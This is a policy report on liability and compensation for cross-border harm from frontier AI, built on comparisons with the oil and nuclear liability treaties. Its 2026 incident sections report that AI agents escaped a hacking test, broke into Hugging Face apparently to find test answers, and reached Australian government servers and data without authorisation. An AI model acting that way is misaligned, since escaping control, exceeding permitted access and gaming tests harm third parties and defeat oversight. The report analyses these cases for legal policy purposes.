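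The lack of a liability ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the Basel and Kiev Protocols both provided for financial limits and compulsory insurance. Their burdens and benefits, however, would fall unevenly across countries. The Kiev Protocol followed a cyanide spill from a Romanian gold mine in 2000, which poisoned rivers in Hungary. Because rivers flow one way, upstream countries would mostly pay and downstream countries would mostly receive, and Hungary is the only country that has ratified. The Basel Protocol's members are mostly developing countries that fear receiving other countries' waste, and the main waste exporters have not joined.

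The oil treaties overcame a similar imbalance between the countries that pay and those that claim. Large importers such as Japan have long coasts to protect, and member states can turn away an uninsured tanker, whatever its flag. Neither protocol gave its members similar leverage over non-members.

### Keeping members paying

States that have joined a fund can still stop reporting or leave. The first oil fund, set up under a 1971 treaty, began to fail after its largest contributors moved to the 1992 Fund. With few importers left to pay, it risked owing more than it could collect. States had to agree a special protocol to end the treaty, which ceased to be in force in 2002, and the fund closed at the end of 2014. A scheme that expects to improve its terms later needs a rule for moving all its members to the new terms together.

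By the 1992 Fund's November 2025 session, companies had paid 99.58 per cent of all the contributions the Fund had ever levied, according to the IOPC Funds. The Fund normally sends no invoice for oil that a government doesn't report, so this figure doesn't count contributions lost this way.

At the end of 2025, 30 member states had oil reports outstanding, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil*. Many lacked only the 2024 report. The Dominican Republic had not completed one for 26 years and Syria for 16, and five other states were at least seven years behind. Some of these countries probably import too little oil to owe much, but nobody can be sure without the reports.

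The Fund has three ways to put pressure on them:

- **Deferring payment.** Since 2016 the Fund has assessed claims from a government that is two or more years behind but postponed paying them until the problem is solved. The measure applies to 13 states for missing reports and to five for unpaid contributions. Djibouti and Guinea are on both lists, so it affects 16 states in all.
- **Estimating the oil.** Since November 2023 the Director has been able to invoice companies on the basis of estimated imports from trusted sources. The secretariat made estimates for six countries, and sent invoices in March 2025 where the governments had not commented. One of the six, Panama, has since completed its reports, but its companies still had unpaid contributions at the end of the year.
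- **Charging the state.** The treaty makes a government liable for any money that the Fund loses because of a missing report. In November 2025 the assembly adopted rules for using this power case by case.

Deferral affects only claims by the government and by public authorities working on its behalf, so it spares people who have no control over their government's paperwork. But it has little effect until a country has a spill, and it may never affect a government with few claims to make. One delegation objected in November that the treaty contains no basis for deferral. Another warned that such measures should not delay compensation in developing countries and small island states.

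Some arrears have nothing to do with unwillingness. The Fund has suspended interest on Iran's debt because sanctions are blocking the payments.

### India's request for a new conference

India wants the levy to fall on more countries and on smaller receivers. In April 2025 it asked the other members to propose that the IMO's Legal Committee convene a conference to amend the 1992 Fund Convention.

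The assembly needs 61 states for a quorum and fewer attended, so a smaller body, the Administrative Council, dealt with the request, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. Nearly every delegation that spoke was sympathetic, but nearly all opposed the proposal.

Other large contributors shared some of India's concerns but feared reopening the treaty. If governments could not agree on a new text, they might end up with competing conventions, as the nuclear states have. One delegation recalled that it had wanted to reopen the treaties some 20 years earlier, when the majority preferred the voluntary agreements under which shipowners reimburse the funds. It now thought the majority had been right.

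Delegations also disagreed about who should pay. The United Arab Emirates, an oil producer, pointed out that the drafters had considered charging producing countries but rejected the idea because of the difficulties it raised. Others warned that a lower threshold would leave the Fund pursuing many small receivers for payment, and that the large number of contributors was one reason the HNS treaty had taken so long. India answered that the HNS preparations had already produced a system for collecting from smaller companies that the Fund could copy. This was reasonable, although the HNS system has not yet collected any money.

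Shipowners had their own reason to leave the treaty alone. The association of the main P&I clubs said that owners and their insurers alone bore about 95 per cent of claims. That figure does not show how the Fund's share was divided among importing countries, which was India's complaint.

India asked for a working group to prepare a more detailed proposal. The Council declined to support a conference and said that any country wanting to pursue the matter should bring evidence of a "compelling need" for change and an assessment of the change's effects. India withdrew its second attempt that November. It could still go to the IMO directly, but it would need 40 other members to join its request, and in April only one other delegation had clearly supported the proposal.

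## Cross-border harm from frontier AI and who can be made to pay today

Nobody has negotiated a liability treaty for AI. People harmed by a foreign AI company are therefore in roughly the same position as the *Torrey Canyon*'s victims in 1967. They need a court that will hear them, a law that helps them and a defendant who will pay. Three incidents in 2026 have begun to test whether victims can find all three.

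| Incident in 2026 | Who suffered harm | Known cost | Claims and payments by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February | Eight dead, about two dozen injured, their families and the school | No total published | 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California; no payment reported |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June | Services Australia, a government agency | Not published | No claim reported |
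| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, an American company | Not published | Hugging Face is not suing, but a campaign group and the state of California are |

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) without the usual safeguards. It was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it found a way to run commands on a server that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the affected agency that it had found no sign of access to patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

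OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By the time of the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites.

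Victims of harm from AI may not notice it as readily as a fisher notices oil on a beach. Services Australia learned of its loss 12 weeks late, from the company that had caused it. Victims cannot claim compensation for harm they don't know about, and a deadline that runs from the accident could expire before they find out. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

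Australia seems to have lost mostly staff time, spent on repairs, a task force and a review of government systems. These losses resemble the search costs Canada claimed after Cosmos 954 fell on its territory. In October the Australian government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It also wants American AI companies to invest in the country, which may make it as reluctant to press a claim as Western governments were after Chernobyl.

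### Hugging Face and its stand-in plaintiffs

In July about 700 agents escaped from an OpenAI test of their ability to exploit software flaws and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days. The company said the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the main loss probably did not cross a border. But the agents seem to have chosen Hugging Face because they expected to find test answers there, and a server in another country could have attracted them for the same reason.

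*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power for research on cyber defence. The request was not for cash, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to it when the article appeared, so the sum is no guide to the damage. Delangue later told CNN that the talks were going well, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). If a well-known technology company in OpenAI's own country is reluctant to sue, a small firm abroad is even less likely to.

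Others have sued instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers. The group argues that the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face would receive nothing, because private plaintiffs cannot obtain damages under the unfair competition law the group relies on.

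California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the agents reached foreign government databases. No court has yet tested these claims. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and the return of unlawful gains, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

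If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $500,000-plus that OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its past incidents. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for instance by the number of people misled. But Services Australia would receive none of the money, because civil penalties in California go to public treasuries there.

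Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost control of its agents, which have hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Nobody appears to have sued over those breaches.

### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest cross-border claims concern deaths. On 10 February an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. The company closed her account without telling the police, and she opened another.

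Victims' families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the school district have sued OpenAI in a federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed a user's account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.

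Mediation failed, and British Columbia's premier said that OpenAI had walked away from it, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI rejects the plaintiffs' account of its internal decisions but says it will continue to engage in good faith, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The victims are easy to identify and their losses are severe, but whether OpenAI caused those losses is much harder to settle because a person did the shooting.

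### Three sizes of harm

Cross-border AI harm comes in at least three sizes, and a compensation scheme that suits one may fail for another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a similar scale of individual, systemic and catastrophic harm.

Frontier AI has already harmed individual victims, if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right about the cause. Tran gives a smaller example, an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but did not pursue the claim. Cases like these require a court and a solvent defendant, but not a compensation fund.

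OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things users had not intended. Most of the losses are probably modest, though nobody has published a total. If each organisation spent 20,000 dollars on checking its systems, together they would have lost about 2 million dollars, but few would hire a lawyer in San Francisco to recover their share. The Johor fishers' oil claims averaged far less than 20,000 dollars, and the fishers could pursue them only because the insurer and the 1992 Fund had opened a claims office.

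Faulty advice could spread losses in the same way. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and gives patients wrong information. The firm would probably be liable at home, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

A catastrophe that no firm could pay for remains a forecast. It could come from an attack that disables power or payment systems in several countries, or from a military system that starts or escalates a conflict. The 2026 breaches make the cyberattack easier to imagine, because AI agents entered other organisations' computers without being told to. They are weak evidence of how likely a very large loss is, because the known damage was small. A developer's high market value would give victims little security, because investors would probably sell its shares as soon as the claims arrived.

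### Whose courts hear the claim

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want to sue OpenAI in its home state, but OpenAI wants them to sue in their own province. American judges can dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently, and they usually give a foreign plaintiff's choice of court less weight than an American's. The judge does not appear to have ruled on this question by 20 November.

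According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs argue for California because nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked there, and because British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. The province also says the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Even if the case is heard in California, the families may not receive American levels of compensation, because the judge may still have to apply British Columbia's law to some questions.

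The province has already had trouble getting evidence from OpenAI through its own authorities. Its privacy commissioner asked the company in February for information about the shooter's use of its products, opened an investigation when it did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in the provincial Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Foreign litigants can ask an American federal court to order disclosure of evidence for use abroad, but the judge may refuse.

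In a copyright case brought by Canadian news publishers, OpenAI argued that Ontario had no jurisdiction over a company with no physical presence there, and that the United States was the better place to sue. The Court of Appeal for Ontario rejected both arguments in November 2026. The court held that a foreign company can do business in Ontario without an office, and that OpenAI had used Ontario users' data, signed contracts there and advertised to customers in the province, according to Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026). It also found that differing American and Canadian answers to a new legal question were not the kind of conflict that would justify sending the case to the United States, according to Oyen Wiggs' *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026).

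The ruling makes it easier for people to sue in their home courts. It concerned only whether the case could go ahead, and the publishers will have to meet a higher standard of proof at trial. An injured person would also have to show a connection with Ontario, which could be either a wrong committed there or business done there.

A victim who wins a judgment at home still has to collect the money from the company. The Ontario court noted that OpenAI had filed no evidence that a Canadian judgment would conflict with American law, according to HeadTopics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*. But no treaty obliges American courts to enforce foreign judgments of this kind. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on the subject. Even if it did ratify, the convention's special rule for injury claims depends on where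 the harmful act took place, not where the victim was, so it would do little for a Canadian family harmed by a decision made in San Francisco.

Enforcement therefore depends mostly on state law. California generally recognises foreign awards of money but not foreign fines, and a judge can refuse an award that offends the state's public policy. Claims over what a chatbot wrote face a further obstacle, because a 2010 federal statute stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American standards for protecting speech. So the Australian mayor might have won at home and still been unable to collect in California.

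### Fault under American law

Congress has passed no statute on liability for AI harm, so victims have to rely on ordinary state law. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the company owed a duty of care and caused the damage by breaching it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it owed anyone a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and says that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot, as it covers books and video games. If that argument succeeds, it could defeat many claims over chatbot advice before a court considers whether the developer was careful.

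Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes it. A developer therefore cannot blame an agent that escapes from a test. But the section does not make the developer strictly liable. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the company can still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the damage.

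Some computer crime laws also allow victims of a breach to sue. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, so Services Australia might be able to sue under it. It would have to show that the access was intentional and that it caused either losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year or one of a few special kinds of harm. The act expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. A developer whose agent broke in during a badly supervised test may have been careless without intending the intrusion. LASST faces a similar difficulty under California's computer crime law, and therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it.

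### The European directives

Consumers in the European Union have better rights on paper. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of fault if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. Psychological harm counts if a doctor can diagnose it. The directive sets no limit on liability, and companies cannot use a contract to take away the victim's rights.

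Several of its rules deal directly with the problems in the Canadian cases:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
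- If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes the firm that stored and shipped the product.
- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model's developer can be a defendant together with the company that built a service on it.

The directive would not have helped the victims of the 2026 test breaches, even in Europe. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies or government agencies, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones running in OpenAI's own tests, so Europe's strictest civil liability rule largely excludes the stage of development that has been most dangerous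 so far. Unlike the oil and nuclear treaties, the directive does not require companies to hold insurance.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants who sue for fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. In 2025 the Commission dropped the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and public bodies, which cannot use the product directive, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary fault rules.

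### Contracts and insurance exclusions

AI companies' standard terms shift losses towards their customers. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe have limited its liability to 100 dollars or the fees paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Licences for open models usually disclaim liability altogether. These clauses do not bind parties that never agreed to them, such as Services Australia or the Tumbler Ridge families. They matter more to a deployer, the firm that uses a developer's model in a product or service. The Southeast Asian chatbot company in Tran's example might have to compensate its patients in full and recover almost nothing from the developer.

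Insurers have begun to stop covering the same losses. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove injury and damage arising from generative AI from general business liability cover. A deployer whose insurer has adopted these clauses may have no cover when its chatbot harms someone, and a small firm could go bankrupt before paying a large award.

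Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear damage too, but reactor operators must hold separate cover for it. No law requires anyone to buy equivalent cover for the AI losses that insurers are excluding. According to Tran, some insurers have started to sell policies for specific risks such as false statements by chatbots, but the firms most likely to cause harm may not buy them.

Proving serious misconduct can also leave the victim unable to recover from the defendant's insurer. California law does not let insurers pay for a policyholder's wilful acts, so a plaintiff who shows that a company knowingly let its agents break into computers may have only the company's own assets to claim against. This is a serious concern if the company is a start-up, but a small one if it is as large as OpenAI.

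### The missing treaty

No treaty gives victims of AI harm a right to compensation from a company, an insurer or a fund. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. It requires states that join to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but it names no liable party and provides no money. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

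Governments cannot easily claim compensation from one another either. Under the Space Liability Convention, the United States must pay for damage that a private American rocket causes on the ground, because it is the launching state. No comparable rule makes it liable for harm caused by a private company's AI agent. Australia would have to show under general international law that the United States had failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. No government brought such a claim against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl.

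## Deciding who would be liable for AI harm, and for which harm

A treaty on AI harm would have to specify who pays and for which harm. Both choices were easier for ships and reactors. A tanker has one registered owner and a reactor has one licence holder, but an AI system's behaviour may depend on several companies and on its user.

### Four candidates

Four parties could take the role that the operator has in the nuclear treaties: the developer, the deployer, the user who gives the model instructions, and the holder of an openly released model, meaning anyone who has downloaded and runs it.

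The nuclear treaties make the plant's operator liable and protect the company that designed and built it. If this rule were copied literally for AI, the deployer would have to pay and the developer, as the system's designer, would be immune.

But the comparison fails for most frontier models, because the developer also runs them. Deployers send requests over the internet to a model on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change it or switch it off, which a reactor supplier cannot do after handing over the plant. The comparison holds only for openly released models, which the developer can no longer control.

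| Candidate | Control over the risk | Ability to insure | Can victims find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Trains, tests and monitors the model, and can switch it off | Best of the four, though few firms share the risk | Yes |
| Deployer | Chooses the task, the tools and the human checks | Weak if the firm is small | Usually |
| User | Chooses the instructions | Almost none | Often not, if the user meant harm |
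| Holder of an open model | Can alter the model and remove its safeguards | Weak, and almost none for individuals | Often not, since nobody keeps a register |

The developer's control is clearest when its own agents cause the harm. After the Medicare breach, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, argued that the precaution could be as simple as "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An agent that researches public spending needs some internet access, so disconnecting it would have stopped its work as well as the breach. But only OpenAI could decide what the agent was allowed to do and who was watching it.

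A deployer controls other risks. For example, a clinic may choose to let a chatbot advise patients without a doctor's check, and the developer may not know. But many deployers are small, and Tran points out that start-ups and small firms, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to bear the risk. Victims would get even less if the user were liable, because a user who sets out to do harm may be dead, as in Tumbler Ridge, or untraceable or unable to pay.

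Open models are the hardest case. Their developers cannot easily recall or repair them once a dangerous ability appears, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The paper, one of whose authors works at Hugging Face, proposes rewarding open research but holding developers responsible for releasing models with "predictably risky capabilities". That is in effect a test of fault, because victims would have to show what the developer could have predicted. A treaty could instead keep the developer strictly liable until someone substantially modifies the model, much as the European product directive treats a firm that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Victims would then have a claim against whoever removed the safeguards, who might be an individual with a rented computer and little money to compensate them.

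### Trout's proposal

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developer liable, but only for what it calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have" caused them. The definition might use a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, types of threat such as chemical or biological weapons, or the people and things affected, such as critical infrastructure.

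For these events the developer's liability to outsiders would be strict, exclusive and limited. The developer would lose most defences but could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to reduce it. Deployers and users would owe victims nothing. The developer would have to carry insurance up to its liability limit.

Trout relies on economic studies that generally find that the developer can prevent harm at the lowest cost. In those studies, the deployer also has a role, but it shrinks as models become more autonomous and as developers know more about them than their customers do. Both conditions fit frontier agents well, but they fit a clinic's chatbot less well because the clinic still decides how much its patients rely on it.

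Trout would set the limit well above what a developer could be expected to pay from its own assets, unlike the limits in the oil and nuclear treaties. Developers would have to insure up to the limit, so victims would get more than they would by suing an uninsured company without a cap, which cannot pay more than it has. Trout suggests that a limit much above 200 billion US dollars would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. The paper gives no calculation for that figure, which is nearly three times what Japan has paid out for Fukushima and more than 12 times the American reactor pool.

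The proposal also uses compulsory insurance premiums to make companies pay for the risk before an accident, because the companies that move fastest in AI may be those that most underestimate its dangers. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, study the risks and lobby for stricter rules, as American nuclear insurers do.

If the developer were exclusively liable above a damage threshold, a careless deployer could escape liability because the harm was larger. With a threshold of 1 billion dollars, a deployer that contributed to the damage could be sued under ordinary law at 900 million dollars but would owe nothing at 1.1 billion. The deployer would therefore have a reason to argue that the damage exceeded the threshold, and the developer would have a reason to dispute it. An exception for recklessness, like the one in the CLC, would reduce this problem but bring the uncertainty seen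 in the *Erika* case.

The words "easily could have" are also a problem in a liability rule. They include near misses, which makes sense for reporting and safety rules, but here they would let a company with a small loss claim under the catastrophe scheme if it convinced a court that events might have gone much worse. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies.

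Trout's later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), describes the proposal more narrowly, as covering a small set of "non-product catastrophic accidents". This presumably leaves faulty products and services to product liability law. The special rule would then apply to events that Europe's product directive largely doesn't cover, such as an agent's escape from a test. The paper also reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but not catastrophes. Some insurers have since begun to exclude AI, so the brokers' expectation may already be too optimistic.

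### Can one party bear the liability?

Tran is more doubtful than Trout about copying the nuclear treaties, after comparing them with schemes for vaccine injuries and financial crises.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, international bodies including the World Health Organization set up no-fault compensation for people injured by vaccines supplied through the Covax programme. Claimants didn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and they could claim even in countries with weak courts. Both features would suit people harmed by a foreign chatbot. But Tran sees less reason for public bodies to pay, because vaccination protected the public, while AI is mostly a commercial business whose owners would keep the profits.

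The financial example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in a crisis. States cooperate there because a delay could quickly hurt them all. Tran thinks an attack on critical infrastructure might create the same urgency, but most AI harm would not. The comparison is useful for emergency help between governments but less so for compensation, since the Fund lends to states and does not pay individuals for their losses.

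The nuclear treaties come closest to what a victim needs, but Tran expects governments to disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover to require. Tran also thinks choosing one liable party in a fragmented supply chain may be "bordering on the practically infeasible". One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a service that a fourth sells abroad. An error in the original model can reach thousands of products, and the company that adapts the model can introduce another error.

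This objection is strong against a rule that makes the last company in the chain liable, but weaker against one that makes the developer of a hosted model liable. There are few such developers, and a victim who knows which model was involved knows whom to sue. If several developers' models caused damage together and nobody could separate their shares, a treaty could let victims claim the whole sum from any one developer, up to that developer's liability limit, as with nuclear operators. Tran still concludes that a workable regime will probably combine strict liability, some channelling and pooled money.

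Critics such as Kapoor have objected that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI with civilian power stations, and a takeover by an AI system that pursues its own goals with a reactor meltdown. They accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear, but argue that lists of AI risks have improved enough for developers to make formal safety cases, as nuclear operators do.

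The reply addresses the weapons comparison but not the rest of the objection. A reactor accident is also a distinct event with a known place and time, and the compensation rules depend on that. A takeover is a poor example for liability law because courts and insurers might no longer be working. The paper makes a better case for preventing accidents than for compensating their victims.

Its main liability proposal is a cap that applies only to developers that a public body has certified as following good safety practice. Victims could break the cap by showing that the developer had no valid certificate, whereas under the CLC they must prove recklessness. The weak point would be the certifier, as with the tanker *Erika*, which RINA had certified before it sank.

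### Harm that passes through a human wrongdoer

Laboratories can usually match spilled oil to a ship's cargo, and instruments can trace a radiation release to a plant. AI harm may be harder to trace because it may leave no physical evidence and may reach the victim through another person's actions.

A shipowner is not liable for oil pollution if a third party wholly caused the damage on purpose, but the nuclear treaties give operators no such defence. Kierans and colleagues describe nuclear operators as liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and suggest that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse. The treaties are stricter than that, because except in war or insurrection an operator is liable for sabotage however good its security was.

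Under the oil rule, OpenAI would argue that the Tumbler Ridge shooter wholly caused the deaths. The families would answer that she was not the only cause if the chatbot had encouraged her, or if the company had ignored a warning it should have passed on. The nuclear rule would take away this defence, but the families would still have to show that the conversations or the company's silence contributed to the killings, because strict liability removes only the need to prove fault.

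The nuclear rule suits cases where a developer's agent breaks into a computer, even if a criminal tricked the agent into doing so. It suits ordinary misuse less well. A person planning a murder might ask a chatbot for information available in any library, and no developer could price the risk of paying for every crime that followed such a conversation.

An AI treaty that copied the exception for armed conflict would also need to define it. Government agencies carry out many of the most damaging cyberattacks, often in peacetime and without admitting it. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts rejected that argument years later. Without a definition in the treaty, a large loss would invite the same dispute.

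### Three ways to define the trigger

A trigger is the test that decides whether the special rules apply. The oil treaties use short definitions of ship, oil and damage as their trigger, and the *Bow Jubail* case showed how much can depend on those definitions. For AI, governments could choose among three types of trigger or combine them.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An authority declares an incident | One decision covers all victims | The authority may delay or refuse |
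| Losses pass a fixed sum | Keeps the scheme for large accidents | Victims may not know for years whether they qualify |
| The harm is on an agreed list | Victims and insurers know the rule in advance | New kinds of harm fall outside |

In the United States, companies lose their usual defences under the Price-Anderson Act if the nuclear regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator declined to do so after the Three Mile Island accident, which did not meet its criteria. Insurers paid claims anyway, but the special rule didn't help anyone. If an AI treaty relied on a similar declaration, any affected state or an independent secretariat would need the power to make it, because the developer's home government would have the best access to the facts but also the strongest reason to protect the company.

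A loss threshold can be applied only after somebody has added up the losses, so it is less objective than it looks. If 10,000 firms each lost 45,000 dollars, the total would be 450 million dollars, and a threshold of 500 million would exclude them all. If another 1,200 firms claimed the same amount, the total would pass the threshold and all the claims would qualify. The total also depends on whose losses count, which matters most when the damage crosses borders.

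A list of covered harms is easiest to insure. It might include unauthorised access to computers by an AI agent, physical injury or damage after an AI system disrupts essential services, and the release of a dangerous substance made with substantial help from a model. Drafters would have to update the list, preferably by the quick procedure that the CLC uses to change its liability limits. They might also keep it short, since the Lugano Convention, which has a long list of dangerous activities, attracted no ratifications.

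According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which types of event they must report. That would speed up reporting. But if the same list were used to decide who received compensation, developers would be setting the terms of their own liability, so states would have to make the final choice of events.

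The best combination is probably a list for entry to the scheme and a threshold only for access to the pooled money. A minister's declaration could create a presumption in the victims' favour, but they could claim without one. A hospital with a modest loss could then claim from the developer under strict liability, without waiting for losses to be added up or for a minister to decide.

### Logs, reports and presumptions

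Trigger rules are of little use to victims who cannot show what the system did. Three remedies could help, and the Medicare breach partly tests each.

Activity logs can preserve evidence that the victim never sees. OpenAI found the June incident in August by reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Few oil spills leave so detailed a record. But the company that may have to pay holds the logs, and it may delete old entries or search them poorly. A treaty could set a minimum time for keeping logs and presume against a developer that cannot produce them. It could do little about a person running an open model at home with logging switched off.

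Kierans and colleagues want a wider set of records, including a statement before training of what a model should be able to do, audits of its internal workings, and a procedure for pausing when unexpected abilities appear. Their strongest example of the need comes from medicine, where they argue that courts struggle to tell a doctor's error from an AI system's malfunction, even when the doctor reviews the system's advice. Making a single party liable would not fully solve this, because the court would still have to decide whether the system's advice contributed to the harm at all.

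Such records would be more useful for proving carelessness. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American ruling that a tugboat owner was negligent for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none. They conclude that courts could hold AI companies to voluntary standards that their competitors also ignore. This would help victims who sue for fault, or who need to prove recklessness to break a liability limit. In Europe, though, the AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office, but not victims, access to a developer's safety documents.

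Victims could learn from incident reports that they have a claim. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI breach. One was to consider making it compulsory to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents within a fixed time. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

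The review also recommended protecting developers that report incidents and near misses, which could work against claimants. The model is Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information about a cyberattack. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) also notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. Protection encourages companies to report, but a victim cannot use a report that stays secret. One compromise would be to give the victim the date, the systems entered and what the agent did there, while protecting the company's own analysis of what went wrong.

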